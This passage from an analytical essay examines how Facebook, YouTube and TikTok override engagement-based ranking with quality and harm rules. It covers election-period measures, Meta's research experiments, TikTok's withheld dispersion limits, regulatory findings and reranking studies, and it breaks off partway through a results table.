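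The timing doesn't fully match the emergency measures. The untrustworthy share stayed low through December, even though Facebook had by then withdrawn many of the rules and González-Bailón and colleagues saw false posts spreading again. The two teams' results may differ because one dataset counts false photos uploaded by users as misinformation, while the other covers only links to news sites. Facebook also kept at least one of its penalties on low-quality publishers.

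Bandy and Diakopoulos (2023) examined the measure that ranked news from credible sources higher and reported minimal changes in total traffic from Facebook to news sites and in views of five prominent outlets. Bagchi and colleagues instead looked at average views per article across many more sources. An estimate of 24% is plausible for the combined effect of the changes on links to news, but nobody outside Meta can tell how much of it came from each measure.

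### What happened without ranking

While these rules were changing, Andrew Guess and colleagues ran an experiment on Facebook and Instagram as part of the same collaboration with Meta, and published it in *Science* in 2023. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) describes the design. In August 2020, Meta invited American adults through a notice at the top of their feeds, and participants agreed to answer five surveys and share data on their activity on the platform. Between 24 September and 23 December, a random group saw the newest posts first, while the others kept the usual ranked feed.

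The chronological feed raised the share of content from untrustworthy sources on Facebook by about 70%, from about 3% of what people saw to roughly 5%. On Instagram, it raised that share by 20%, from about 1% to roughly 1.2%. But on Facebook it also cut exposure to uncivil content by almost half and lowered the share of posts from politically like-minded sources from 53.7% to 48.1%.

Cunningham and colleagues report that participants with the chronological feed spent 20% less time on Facebook and 10% less on Instagram. Some of that time moved to TikTok and YouTube. The drop in use partly offset the increase in untrustworthy content. If participants saw 20% fewer posts on Facebook but the untrustworthy share was 1.7 times as high, they saw 36% more untrustworthy posts (0.8 × 1.7 = 1.36). The same calculation gives an 8% increase on Instagram.

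None of this significantly changed how hostile participants were to the other party, how polarised their views on issues were, how much they knew about politics, or whether they said they had voted.

Cunningham (2023), who also led the workshop paper, objects to reading such results as "no effect". Effects on hostility between parties were below 0.03 standard deviations, with a margin of error of about the same size. Over 40 years, that hostility grew by 1.1 standard deviations in the United States, or a little under 0.03 a year. Participants had been in the experiment for about six weeks, on average, when they answered the relevant survey. At the national rate, hostility would grow by about 0.003 standard deviations in that time, a tenth of what the experiment could detect, so the result would have looked the same even if Facebook had caused all of the growth.

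Cunningham doubts that social media caused the rise in hostility. Hostility had been rising for two decades before social media existed, it rose quickly among people who were seldom online, and other countries with as much social media show no consistent trend in hostility. These are better reasons for scepticism than the experiment provides.

### Was the ranked feed normal?

Bagchi and colleagues published their estimate as an objection to this experiment. Partway through, Meta had changed the ranked feed with emergency measures that Guess and colleagues did not report. Readers could therefore conclude that Facebook's everyday ranking filters out unreliable sources, even though the experiment had compared the chronological feed with a temporarily stricter ranked feed.

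By a rough calculation, the emergency measures could account for almost half of the difference in the untrustworthy share between the ranked and chronological feeds. In the experiment, that share was 41% lower in the ranked feed, so if the chronological share is set at 100, the ranked share is 59. If the measures lowered the ranked share by 24%, it would have been about 78 without them (59/0.76), only 22% below the chronological share.

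These figures probably favour the objection in one respect, because the changes that Bagchi and colleagues detected began on 3 November, almost six weeks into the 13-week experiment. The two teams also defined untrustworthy sources differently. Even on these figures, the ranked feed would have shown a smaller share of unreliable content. That difference may have come from Facebook's ordinary quality scores rather than from predicted engagement.

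The changes also make the null results on attitudes harder to interpret. If Facebook's ordinary ranking made people more hostile, a cleaned-up version would have a weaker effect, so moving people off it would change their attitudes less.

Guess and colleagues stood by their methods and results, and pointed out that they had warned against simple conclusions. Their original paper did say that a different ranking system might have produced different results. That is a fair defence of their wording, but telling readers that the ranking had changed during the study would have been much more useful than a general warning. *Science* ran an editorial about the problem. Its editor, Holden Thorp, said that no correction was warranted, according to a Wall Street Journal report excerpted in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*. Meta said it had been open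 with the researchers about its actions.

Bagchi and colleagues also warn that a company could change its ranking to look good while researchers are studying it. They don't show that Meta did this, and the election gave the company an obvious reason to change its ranking when it did. Talia Stroud, one of the project's academic leaders, had already distanced the team from Meta's public statements about the findings, saying in Platformer's *How Facebook does (and doesn’t) shape our political views* that the papers' conclusions "don't support all of those statements".

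### Removing the repeat offenders

A chronological feed removes predicted engagement and many quality rules together, so it can't isolate the effect of an override. Another experiment from the same project, reported in *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues, 2026), isolates it much better. It kept the ranked feed but, for half of its nearly 16,000 volunteers, removed posts from sources that had repeatedly published misinformation. This lasted three months around the election, and exposure to these sources in the feed fell by about 70%.

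The researchers had also measured how much of this content everyone saw, using data on 231 million American Facebook accounts. Untrustworthy sources made up 1.1% of what the median user saw, but 23% of users received nearly 80% of all such content. Users in that group saw, on average, about 13 times as much of it as other users. For the most exposed 2.5%, these sources supplied around 60% of the political and social content they saw from pages and groups.

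Removing the posts had no measurable effect on any of the outcomes the researchers chose in advance, including belief in false claims, the ability to recognise them, polarisation and trust in the media. This held even for the heaviest consumers, though the estimates for them are less precise. Magdalena Wojcieszak, one of the researchers, says in the University of Warsaw's *Content exposure on social media* that people who see such content already hold strong views and may seek it out.

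*Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (UTS, 2026), by the misinformation researcher Marian-Andrei Rizoiu, describes several limits of the experiment. It removed only about three of the 250 posts that a Facebook user saw each day. The emergency measures were also reducing untrustworthy content in the comparison group's feeds. A source counted as untrustworthy only after fact-checkers had flagged it at least twice, and they published only about 300 American fact-checks in January 2020. By one estimate, unflagged misleading posts about COVID-19 vaccines had 46 times the total impact of flagged ones.

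The experiment is strong evidence that Facebook could sharply reduce exposure to sources it had already identified. Removing a few of their posts a day for three months did not change people's views. But the experiment can't show whether years of such posts had helped to form those views, or what would happen if everyone's friends stopped seeing the posts too.

### Less weight on comments and shares

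Facebook has also changed how it ranks whole topics. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021, from internal documents, that in the spring of 2020 the company had reduced the influence of predicted resharing on political and health posts, after tests showed that this lowered the spread of false content. An employee wrote in a memo that Zuckerberg would not extend the change to other topics if it caused a material loss of engagement. Facebook thus let harm reduction override engagement where the danger was clearest and the loss of engagement was limited.

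In 2021 Facebook went further with political posts and stopped counting predicted comments and shares toward their scores. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2023 that after a broader attempt to play down politics, views of publishers that Facebook considered high quality fell more than views of less trusted ones, and complaints about misinformation rose. Applying one rule to the whole topic seems to have hurt good posts more than bad ones.

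In a small test in 2020, Facebook got better results by adding a prediction to its ranking of political posts: whether each person would say that a post was worth their time. Views of misinformation fell by 12% over 15 days, according to an internal document that Cunningham and colleagues cite. This is less than a fifth of the reduction that Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues achieved by removing known offenders, but the prediction could demote a new false post before a fact-checker had seen it. The test was too short to show whether the effect would have lasted once publishers adapted.

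### When the demotions failed

In March 2022, The Verge reported on an internal account of what Facebook engineers called a "massive ranking failure". The previous October, they had noticed a surge of misinformation in the feed. Facebook should have been demoting posts from repeat offenders but was giving them normal distribution, and their views rose by as much as 30% worldwide. The engineers couldn't find the cause. The surge faded after a few weeks and then returned several times, until the engineers fixed the fault on 11 March. The fault had also affected the demotion of probable nudity, violence and Russian state media.

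The fault is useful evidence because Facebook didn't choose when it happened, though it wasn't randomly assigned either. If demotion failed completely at the peak and views rose by 30%, then demotion had been preventing 30 of every 130 views, or 23%. If it failed only for some posts or users, its normal effect was larger. Changes in the news could also have raised or lowered views.

A Meta spokesperson confirmed that the company had found inconsistencies in demotion on five occasions, but said they had caused only "small, temporary increases" in its internal metrics and no meaningful long-term effect. A 30% rise may fit that description, since a rare kind of content would still be a small share of everything people see. The flaw had entered the system in 2019 without any noticeable effect. The length of the failure is more troubling, because engineers needed about five months to repair the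 flaw even after they saw the numbers rise. Outsiders had no way to notice, because Facebook's published rules did not change.

### What Meta gave up in 2025

On 7 January 2025, Meta announced that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and stop demoting posts that fact-checkers had rated false. It also said it was ending most demotions of posts that its systems predicted might break the rules, and would require more confidence for the rest. This is close to the opposite of proportional demotion, which had relied on low-confidence predictions to reach most harmful posts. Meta argued that its systems had been making too many mistakes and limiting legitimate political debate. Such mistakes matter, but requiring more confidence also means missing more harmful posts.

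Meta also reversed its policy on politics. It would phase political content back into people's feeds and treat political posts from accounts they follow more like any other post, using signals such as what they like and view. Engagement therefore regained influence over political content, where Facebook had restricted it most.

Facebook's fact-checking program in the United States ended in April 2025. UTS reports that Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues acknowledge the intervention they tested "is no longer possible" there, because Facebook used fact-checkers' ratings to identify repeat offenders. They warn that exposure "could increase considerably". The replacement, Community Notes, lets users write corrections and publishes those that people with differing views rate as helpful. Notes reduce resharing once they appear, but they usually arrive after a post has spread. In March 2026, Meta's Oversight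 Board judged them an inadequate substitute for fact-checking.

Meta's enforcement report for the first quarter of 2025 provides an early but indirect measurement. Violent and graphic content rose from 0.06–0.07% of Facebook views to about 0.09%, and bullying and harassment also increased slightly. Meta said mistaken removals in the United States had halved. These figures cover only content that breaks the rules, so exposure to misinformation could have risen much more or not at all.

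Measuring it has also become harder. González-Bailón and colleagues and Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues both relied on fact-checkers' ratings, and a count based on new American ratings would now fall towards zero regardless of what people saw. Researchers could still use outside ratings of news sites, as Bagchi and colleagues did, but by 2024 Facebook had gone two years without updating the dataset they used.

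## What TikTok's limits on repeated content changed

Facebook and YouTube mostly aim their rules at videos or sources that someone has judged to be bad. TikTok also has a rule, which it calls dispersion, for videos that are acceptable individually. It limits how many similar videos appear close together. Feeds can still narrow to one distressing theme. TikTok has run an experiment that could show how much worse feeds would be without the rule, but the results do not appear to be public.

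### How watching becomes a request for more

In *An update on our work to safeguard and diversify recommendations* (2021), TikTok gave an early description of the problem with repeated content. Someone who has just gone through a breakup might come across a video about one. TikTok wrote that such content "may be fine as a single video but problematic if viewed in clusters", and gave extreme dieting and sadness as other examples.

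In *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'*, Martin (2026) reports that European investigators looked at trends such as "what I eat in a day", in which people show their meals. Videos like these can be legal and within TikTok's rules, so a classifier that judges each video separately should pass most of them.

TikTok's ranking system causes the repetition. TikTok explains in an introduction to its recommender that the system predicts how likely someone is to finish, skip or like a video, and to view it for a certain time. When someone watches sad videos for longer, other sad videos therefore score higher, whether the person watched out of interest or because they were already unhappy. The more a user interacts with one type of content, the more of it the feed recommends, according to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in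 breach*, published in November 2026.

A simplified example shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose that 5% of someone's feed is about sadness, and that they watch those videos for 20 seconds each and all others for 10. Suppose also that each theme's share of the next batch equals its share of viewing time in the last one. Then

new share = r × share / (r × share + 1 − share)

where r is how many times as long the person watches a sad video as any other. Each batch multiplies the odds of a sad video by r. At r = 2, the share rises from 5% to 10%, 17%, 30%, 46% and then 63% in five batches. If the person watched sad videos for only 10% longer than others, the share would take 30 batches to reach 48%. But with ten short videos in a batch, that is only 300 videos.

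TikTok's actual ranker uses many other signals, and people get tired of a theme, so the growth may well be slower or stop early. Still, a small, steady difference in viewing can change a feed, even if the person never likes, shares or searches for anything.

### What is public about dispersion

According to TikTok's introduction, the system ranks the videos, then replaces some of them if consecutive videos are too similar. Other rules apply at various points, including one that keeps videos by people under 16 out of the feed.

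The simplest similarity rules use facts the system already has about a video. TikTok wrote in 2021 that it won't recommend two videos in a row from the same creator or with the same sound. Dispersion extends this idea to themes, which requires a model to identify what a video is about. The system then has to count the nearby videos in the feed on that theme and skip the next one if there are too many.

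*Measuring Risk* (Chapman and Steinberg, 2026) lists three of the themes that TikTok disperses, taken from the company's 2025 risk assessment for the European Union: borderline extreme dieting and fitness, mental health narratives, and adult nudity and sexual activity. TikTok can also remove content or exclude some topics from the feed altogether, and dispersion is the mildest of the three measures.

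Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, points out that TikTok doesn't state in the same assessment how much repetition it tolerates. The company writes only that it "adjusts risk tolerance based on the latest information". Outsiders can't tell from this whether the limit is two videos in ten or six in ten, or whether it is stricter for a 14-year-old.

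The effect of a limit depends as much on how TikTok groups videos into themes as on the number it allows. If it allowed two videos on a theme in every ten, someone who watched 540 videos a day, as one teenager discussed below did, could still see 108 on that theme every day. Sadness, loneliness and breakups could together make up six of every ten videos if each counted as a separate theme, but only two if they counted as one.

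Spacing also doesn't control what someone sees over a week. In 2021 TikTok wrote that it was also trying to recognise when a narrow type of content, such as videos about loneliness or weight loss, made up most of what a person watched. To do this, TikTok would have to count what the person watches over a longer period and decide what to show them instead.

A limit that acts after ranking also leaves the predictions unchanged. In the example above, if sad videos were capped at 20% of the feed, the person would still spend a third of their viewing time on them, so the ranker would keep giving them high scores. Their share of the feed would start rising again if the cap lapsed, or if a new kind of sad video appeared that the model didn't recognise.

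### Fifteen million users without the limits

In August 2026, Bloomberg reported on a confidential TikTok document about the early history of these limits. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *TikTok withheld a safety fix from millions, document shows*, TikTok changed its algorithm in 2021 to avoid flooding people with harmful content, but kept 10% of American users, about 15 million people, on the old version. The test ran for up to a year to measure whether the safer feed reduced "stickiness", or how much people keep using the app.

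TikTok wrote the 14-page document in March 2023, after *Businessweek* asked about teen safety. It concerns the account of a 16-year-old boy who was in the holdout and died by suicide in February 2022. TikTok's reviewers went through the 7,563 videos he had seen in his last two weeks. They found that 73% had themes such as sadness or personal struggle but complied with TikTok's rules, while almost 10% broke them. The company's "filter bubble prevention strategies", probably dispersion or an early form of it, "did not take effect on this user by design".

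Those figures come to about 540 videos a day, of which nearly 400 had sad themes but didn't break TikTok's rules. Better moderation alone would have changed little, because even if TikTok had removed every video that broke its rules, about 81% of the rest (73 of every 90) would still have had sad themes. This is a clear case of harm that a check on individual videos would miss.

But this was one account, and TikTok examined it after the boy had died, so it is not evidence of what most of the 15 million saw. It also doesn't prove that the feed caused his death, or that the limits would have worked for him, since a classifier might have missed some of the videos and a loose threshold might have let many through.

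The holdout compared otherwise similar people with and without the limits, so it could answer the broader question of whether a harm rule can override watch time. It is a better test than anything YouTube has published about its borderline rule. But no results appear to be public on whether people with the limits saw fewer sad videos or spent less time in the app. *Senators press TikTok over withholding of safety features for some users* (Reddick, 2026) and Reuters describe the test's size and purpose, but not these results.

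In reply to Bloomberg, TikTok said it continued to invest significantly in safety, including systems and teams that remove content that breaks its guidelines. This reply doesn't address the 73%, which didn't break those guidelines.

Two US senators, Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal, accused TikTok of withholding a critical safety measure to learn whether protecting users would hurt its finances. *TikTok's safety experiment* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that they sent the company 13 questions, due by 1 September. They asked for the complete document and a list of every American experiment in which TikTok had withheld, delayed or weakened a safety feature, with the number of minors in each. The answers would show how common the practice was, but the senators would also need to ask for the experiments' results to learn whether the limits work.

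The argument for a holdout is that without one, a company can't know whether its safety rule has any effect. A rule that seems protective may fail, or may push people towards something worse. TikTok had also said publicly in December 2021 that it was "testing" ways to avoid runs of similar videos, but it didn't mention withholding these measures from a group of users.

That argument justifies some holdout, but not one of this size if the aim was to measure use. If daily time on the app varies between people with a standard deviation of 90 minutes, a holdout of 15 million people would measure the effect on average daily use to within about three seconds. With 15,000 people, the margin would be about a minute and a half, which is surely precise enough to decide whether a safety feature reduces use too much. A very large holdout makes more sense for detecting rare and serious harm. But anyone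 looking for such harm should have planned to stop the test early if they found it, and had little reason to include minors in the unprotected group.

TikTok could also have tested the limits without removing them for anyone, by giving a random group a stricter limit once everyone had the ordinary one. Comparing the groups would show whether tighter spacing reduces exposure further and how it affects use of the app. It would not show what the ordinary limit had achieved, but it is arguably the more useful test for a company deciding where to set the threshold.

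### What New York alleges about Algo Refresh

TikTok also lets users refresh their feed, which is meant to replace recommendations based on what they watched before. Netsafe's leaflet *Control your scroll* calls this an easy way to "completely reset" a feed that has become irrelevant or repetitive.

New York's attorney general, Letitia James, alleges that TikTok selected thousands of users, including teenagers and children, who had chosen to use features such as Algo Refresh, and gave them versions that didn't work. According to the state's lawsuit, these users believed they had refreshed their feeds, but their recommendations didn't change. *TikTok gave teens, children placebo safety feature in experiment, New York alleges* (Novak Jones, 2026) reports on a version of the lawsuit that a judge unsealed on 7 October.

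TikTok allegedly ran these tests repeatedly in 2023 to compare how long people stayed on the site with and without the working tool, and how this affected advertising revenue. The lawsuit quotes a TikTok product manager for digital well-being who objected that the feature was "about algorithm transparency and control" and that a placebo group "completely conflicts with that".

TikTok has broadly denied New York's allegations in court. A spokesperson told Reuters that "like most companies, we regularly test new products and features" to understand how they work in the real world. That is a reasonable defence of testing in general, but it isn't a reason for people who asked for a different feed to believe they got one.

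There is a statistical reason to use a placebo. People who refresh their feeds probably differ from those who don't, so comparing the two groups would mislead. TikTok could have shown the button to a random half of its users, but if only 2% of them pressed it, the average effect across everyone who saw it would be a fiftieth of the effect on those who pressed it. Detecting an effect that small takes about 2,500 times as many people, so a test that needed 4,000 people with a placebo would need around 10 million without one. That is inconvenient, but an app with more than a billion users could do it without deceiving anyone.

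People refresh a feed to get rid of unwanted videos, so the natural test is whether those videos come back. The alleged measurements of time on the site are a poor substitute, because that time could rise whether people liked their new feed or soon fell back into the old one.

New York also alleges that TikTok told people the refresh tool would reset the algorithm when the change was only temporary. The earlier example suggests how even a genuine refresh could wear off. If it returned sad videos to 5% of the feed and the person still watched them twice as long as anything else, sad videos would again pass 60% of the feed after five batches. A lasting refresh would have to change how the ranker responds to that person's viewing, or keep a limit on the theme they wanted to leave.

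James first sued TikTok in 2024, and her lawsuit is one of more than two dozen that states have brought against the company. In September 2026, TikTok settled the first of these due to go to trial, agreeing to pay Alabama up to $300 million and to change how the app works for teenagers there. According to Martin, European officials told reporters that the settlement "does not go as deep" into the recommendation system as their own case. This suggests that the settlement is not mainly about ranking, though the officials had an interest in making their own case look stronger.

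### The European Commission's findings

On 6 November 2026, the European Commission, which enforces the EU's Digital Services Act, announced its preliminary view that TikTok had not properly assessed the risk of "rabbit holes" or done enough to reduce it. In February it had reached a similar view about features such as autoplay and infinite scroll (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). Officials told Martin that the November case was the first in which EU regulators directly challenged a major social media platform's engagement-based recommendations.

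Investigators obtained internal material from TikTok and studied about 20,000 videos, choosing ones that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules. Specialists in mental health and the design of recommender systems advised them. One official described chains of "hundreds or even thousands of videos of the same kind of content".

The Commission found each of TikTok's main remedies inadequate. It concluded that refreshing the feed helps only briefly, and that pressing "not interested" stops working after a while because the algorithm prioritizes viewing time over the user's choice. Efforts to diversify the feed "do not sufficiently reduce how often similar content is recommended", according to the press release quoted in Bot Mutiny's *European Commission Preliminarily Finds TikTok's For You Feed Breaches Digital Services Act* (2026).

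That wording leaves open whether dispersion has some effect. Suppose the rule cuts the share of videos about sadness in an unhappy person's feed from 70% to 35%. TikTok could truthfully say that the rule halves exposure, even if the Commission fairly objected that about a third of the videos is still far too many. The Commission's evidence covers what remains with the rule in place. Measuring how much the rule removes requires a comparison such as TikTok's holdout.

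TikTok's risk assessment doesn't settle this either. Isola explains that the company gives a single rating to a broad category called "Online Engagement Risks", which includes extended use, social comparison and repeated content. It rates the risk as medium-high before its safeguards and medium after them. The lower rating draws on removals of videos that broke the rules on self-harm and dangerous challenges. But dispersion applies to videos that TikTok doesn't remove, so more removals wouldn't necessarily make feeds less repetitive.

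The assessment also reports that 2,619,937 people in the EU had filtered words or hashtags by March 2025. Chapman and Steinberg object that nobody can tell from such a figure whether the tool is working. Someone might filter one hashtag and get the same videos under another. It would be useful to know how much of a person's feed was on the filtered subject before they set up the filter and a month later.

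TikTok called the Commission's statements "fundamentally inaccurate" and said they misrepresented the platform's architecture and its commitment to safety, as Chan (2026) reports in *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*. The company also said it gives users "direct and intuitive control". In its public reply, TikTok didn't say which statements were wrong or offer its own figures. It can now examine the Commission's file and respond in writing before any final decision.

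### How far others can check the findings

The Commission has kept its specific test methods secret so that platforms can't detect the tests and behave differently during them. A company could, for example, tighten dispersion for any account that behaved like a test account. An official also said the investigators hadn't needed "access to the exact algorithm", which makes sense because the complaint concerns what appears in the feed.

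But secrecy leaves outsiders with little information. The 20,000 videos equal only about 37 days of viewing at the rate of the teenager in TikTok's review. They could also have come from 100 accounts that watched 200 videos each, which would be a much better sample. The result would depend on how long the accounts watched sad videos, whether they skipped everything else, and how close in theme two videos had to be to count as similar. As with the YouTube audits, test accounts can't show how many people fall into a rabbit hole.

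The Commission could publish much more without revealing which accounts it had used, so TikTok would be no better able to recognise its tests. For example, the Commission could give the average share of similar videos in a feed, the length of the longest runs of similar videos, and how both changed in the days after someone pressed "not interested".

The best independent check on the Commission's findings is the study by Kaplan and colleagues, which tested whether users can get TikTok to stop showing them a topic. The feed responded to explicit signals, and "not interested" was the most effective of those tested, but topics often filled the feed again once accounts stopped using the button. This fits the Commission's finding that the button stops working after a while, but it doesn't support the stronger claim that viewing time always counts for more than a user's choice.

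TikTok might treat videos about mental health or body image differently from other topics, since it spreads some of them out in the feed. Amnesty International's *European Commission must urgently enforce landmark law to stop TikTok’s addictive harms* (2026) reports that its research in France in October 2025 found that the feed still drew young people who showed an interest in mental health into narrower and more harmful content. Amnesty is a campaigning organisation, but its finding is consistent with the Commission's. Earlier in 2025, Amnesty had asked TikTok what had changed since its previous research. According to Amnesty's *TikTok fails to address risks to children and young people’s mental health*, the company listed mostly existing measures and gave no evidence of new ones aimed at rabbit holes.

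Together, these findings are good evidence that dispersion doesn't reliably stop one theme from filling a feed. They are much weaker evidence of how often this happens to ordinary users, because nobody outside TikTok has a representative record of what those users see.

### What ranking by stated interests would change

The Commission wants TikTok to change the feed's design. Its suggestions include relying more on what users say they want, making the controls easier to find and use, and testing the algorithm regularly. The most radical suggestion is to stop using viewing time to make recommendations. Officials described the case as a "scene setter" for the proposed KIDS Act, which would restrict engagement-based ranking for children.

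Removing viewing time may achieve little if TikTok keeps closely related signals, such as finishing or skipping a video, which its introduction lists separately. If every video in the earlier example lasts 20 seconds, the person watches each sad video to the end and leaves the others halfway through. Completion rate then differs by the same factor of two as viewing time did, so a ranker that used completion rate instead would narrow the feed just as quickly. To break the loop, TikTok would have to drop or weaken every signal based on how long someone watches, both in ranking and in choosing candidates.

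TikTok would then have far less information, because most people rarely press a button and new users have stated no interests. It would probably have to ask people directly, for example when they join and occasionally afterwards. Its existing Manage Topics setting lets people turn subjects up or down, but a person who never opens the settings would get a feed based mostly on what is popular or on what similar users like. Some would find that duller, and they might have to skip more videos to find something they want.

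Likes are explicit feedback, but the Commission named both liking and watching as behavior that TikTok wrongly treats as a sign of positive interest in potentially harmful content. Someone might like a sad video to show sympathy with the person in it. If TikTok dropped viewing time and gave more weight to likes, that like would influence the feed more than before.

Stated interests, like surveys, don't protect people who want more of the same. A teenager unhappy with their body may sincerely ask for weight-loss videos, and a feed built on explicit preferences would supply them. To protect that teenager, TikTok would still need an override such as dispersion, with a threshold strict enough to make a difference.

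A strict threshold would also hold back videos about recovery, unless TikTok's models could distinguish them from harmful ones. TikTok could reduce this problem by applying the limit only to the feed, so that people could still find recovery videos through search and the accounts they follow.

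## What overrides do to viewing time and to viewers

A rule that demotes engaging videos should reduce viewing on a platform somewhat, because it shows people something other than what the ranker predicted they would watch. In the two cases with public long-run results, quality rules reduced use at first but later increased it.

### A loss after three weeks, a gain after three months

When YouTube began demoting tabloid-style videos, it exempted a holdout group from the change. After three weeks, viewers under the new rule were watching 0.5% less than the holdout group, but after three months they were watching more. Cunningham and colleagues take this account from a 2017 book by John Doerr, which quotes Goodrow.

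In its 2021 post, YouTube mentioned only the gain, which it put at 0.5% "over the course of 2.5 months". Suppose this was the gain at the end of that period, and that the effect rose in a straight line from week 3 to week 11. The rule would then have reduced watch time by almost 0.9% on the first day, and the losses would have ended in week 7. If the gain stayed at 0.5% after week 11, it would have made up for the early losses by about week 15. Someone who checked after two weeks would have seen a loss of about 0.6%.

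Facebook ran the opposite test, giving a random group of users a feed with fewer quality terms in the ranking formula. Removing the terms for clickbait and for "ad farms", sites built mainly to show advertisements, made the biggest difference. After one month these users were more active by most measures, with about 0.4% more impressions, but after two years they were less active than users with the full set of rules. Cunningham and colleagues do not report the size of the later difference.

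The two-year result is harder to interpret than the one-month result. Facebook kept changing its rules, so the two groups' feeds probably differed in other ways by the end. The users without the rules also saw posts from publishers who had adapted to the rules that applied to everyone else, so a Facebook with no such rules for anyone might have lost more.

Both results make sense if low-quality content holds attention during a visit but makes people less keen to return. Total use is the number of visits multiplied by the time per visit. If a rule immediately cuts time per visit by 1% and raises the number of visits by 0.2% each week, total use is down about 0.8% after one week and up about 1% after ten.

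### How a short test can reject a useful rule

A rule like YouTube's could fail the usual launch test of a week or two. If it did, nobody would learn what it would have done by the third month, because long-run holdouts cover only changes that have launched. A change that promoted clickbait could pass the same test. Individual teams often have targets for short-run engagement, which adds to the problem, according to Cunningham in *Ranking by Engagement*.

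Short tests can also understate how much a feed change reduces use. In a 2018 experiment that Cunningham and colleagues cite, Facebook gave some users a mostly chronological feed. Their time on the site had fallen 3% after ten days and was still falling when the experiment ended. In the 2020 election experiment described earlier, the loss averaged 20% over three months. Twitter users the company had kept on a chronological feed since 2016 had about 38% fewer impressions a day. The experiments differed in design, so the figures don't form a single trend, but they suggest that ten days was too short to see most of the loss.

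A longer test doesn't always favour the less engaging feed. Cunningham reports that ranking by predicted engagement consistently produces higher long-run retention than a chronological feed. Quality rules seem to help when added to engagement ranking, but there is little evidence that they would help if they replaced it.

Companies have practical reasons for relying on short tests. Finding the weights that maximise long-run retention would take many large experiments lasting months, so companies can try only a few of the possible combinations. They could instead estimate the weights from ordinary usage data, but people who watch better videos may differ in other ways from people who don't. A reasonable compromise would be to test a promising quality rule for three months and decide in advance how large an early loss to accept.

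YouTube says that it already bars ads from much borderline content and that many advertisers avoid the rest. Losing an hour of viewing from these videos therefore costs the company less revenue than losing an average hour. A team that judged a harm rule only by watch time would overestimate its cost.

### What companies choose to disclose

YouTube concluded in its post that "Responsibility is good for business". The tabloid test supports this, but readers can't know how many other tests YouTube ran. If it had tested ten quality rules, and five raised long-run watch time while five lowered it, publishing one of the successes would have produced the same public evidence we have now. Selective disclosure can also mislead readers about a single test. The post omits the three-week figure, so its readers can't tell that the rule lowered watch time at first.

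Facebook's results are less open to this objection because they come from leaked documents and a journalist's book. But leakers and journalists also choose what to publish, and may prefer findings that embarrass the company.

A more important limit is the kind of content involved. People often regret clicking on tabloid videos, clickbait and ad farms, so viewers would plausibly come back more often without them. There is much less reason to expect that someone who enjoys flat-earth videos would come back more often if a rule took them away. YouTube has said how much recommended viewing of borderline videos fell, but not how the 2019 rule affected total watch time. TikTok's holdout could show how much watch time is lost by limiting repeated themes, but its results aren't public either.

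Participants in the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe generally believed that many types of quality metric significantly increase long-run retention. Their belief carries some weight because several of them had seen results that remain private. But it doesn't show which harm rules reduce platform use in the long run, and those are the rules a company would have the strongest commercial reason to weaken.

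### Demoting hostile posts on X

Outside researchers can change a feed without the company's help by using a browser extension. When someone opens the site, the extension intercepts the posts, sends them to the researchers' server and displays them in a new order. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used this method on X with 1,256 Americans before the 2024 presidential election. *Science* published the study in 2025.

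A language model scored each political post from 0 to 8, with one point for each kind of hostile or antidemocratic attitude the post expressed, such as partisan animosity, support for partisan violence or opposition to cooperation between the parties. Posts with four or more points counted as polarising and made up about 11% of what participants saw. After three days without changes, the researchers spent seven days pushing these posts far down the feed for one group and adding more of them for another. Each group had its own control group.

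Demotion cut exposure to polarising posts by 91%. Participants' feelings towards the other party became 2.1 degrees warmer on a "feeling thermometer", a survey scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.15 to 4.06, so the true effect could be close to zero. But the other group, which saw 23% more polarising posts, became 2.5 degrees colder, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

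In short surveys inside the feed, participants who saw fewer polarising posts rated their anger about 5 points lower and their sadness about 4 points lower on a 100-point scale. A survey the day after the experiment found no significant difference in emotions, so these effects probably faded quickly.

Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in engagement, but their experiment was too small to rule out a meaningful drop. Participants liked 4.15% of posts with demotion and 4.96% without it, and reshared 0.46% compared with 0.74%. These differences could be due to chance, but if they are real, they are relative drops of 16% and 38%, large enough for any platform to notice.

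There is some reason to think the true loss was small. Polarising posts got no more engagement than other political posts, so replacing one with the other should lose little. Political posts as a whole got more engagement than non-political ones, so a rule that replaced politics with sport might lose more.

### Five rankers on three sites

In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) extended the method to Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the same election. They randomly assigned 9,386 people to the platforms' usual ranking or to one of five alternatives, three of which they had chosen through a competition.

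Two of the rankers reordered posts and comments by how "bridging" they were, meaning how likely to build understanding between people who disagree. Uprank Bridging averaged six scores from Google classifiers, for qualities such as reasoning, compassion and curiosity. Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic also subtracted points:

score = bridging − ½ × persuasion − ½ × toxicity

Here "persuasion" covers tactics such as fearmongering, stereotyping and moral outrage. A compassionate but angry post with values of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 would score 0.3 and rank below a milder post with values of 0.4, 0 and 0. Neither ranker used predicted engagement, so each fully overrode the platform's order, but only among the 50 or so posts the platform had already selected. On average, posts moved by about 30% of the list's length.

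The other three rankers brought in new posts. Challenging Stereotypes replaced the most political fifth of the feed, mostly with surprising posts, such as one about a prominent conservative supporting a Democrat. Diverse Approval replaced political posts with others that a language model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would find valuable. Add News inserted posts from credible news outlets without removing any.

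The table gives polarisation and reported experiences in standard deviations and time in minutes a day. Asterisks mark results significant at the 5% level.

| Ranker | Polarisation | Reported experiences | Facebook | Reddit | X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | −0.19 | +0.15 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042* | −0.016 | −0.37* | −0.22* | +0.48* |
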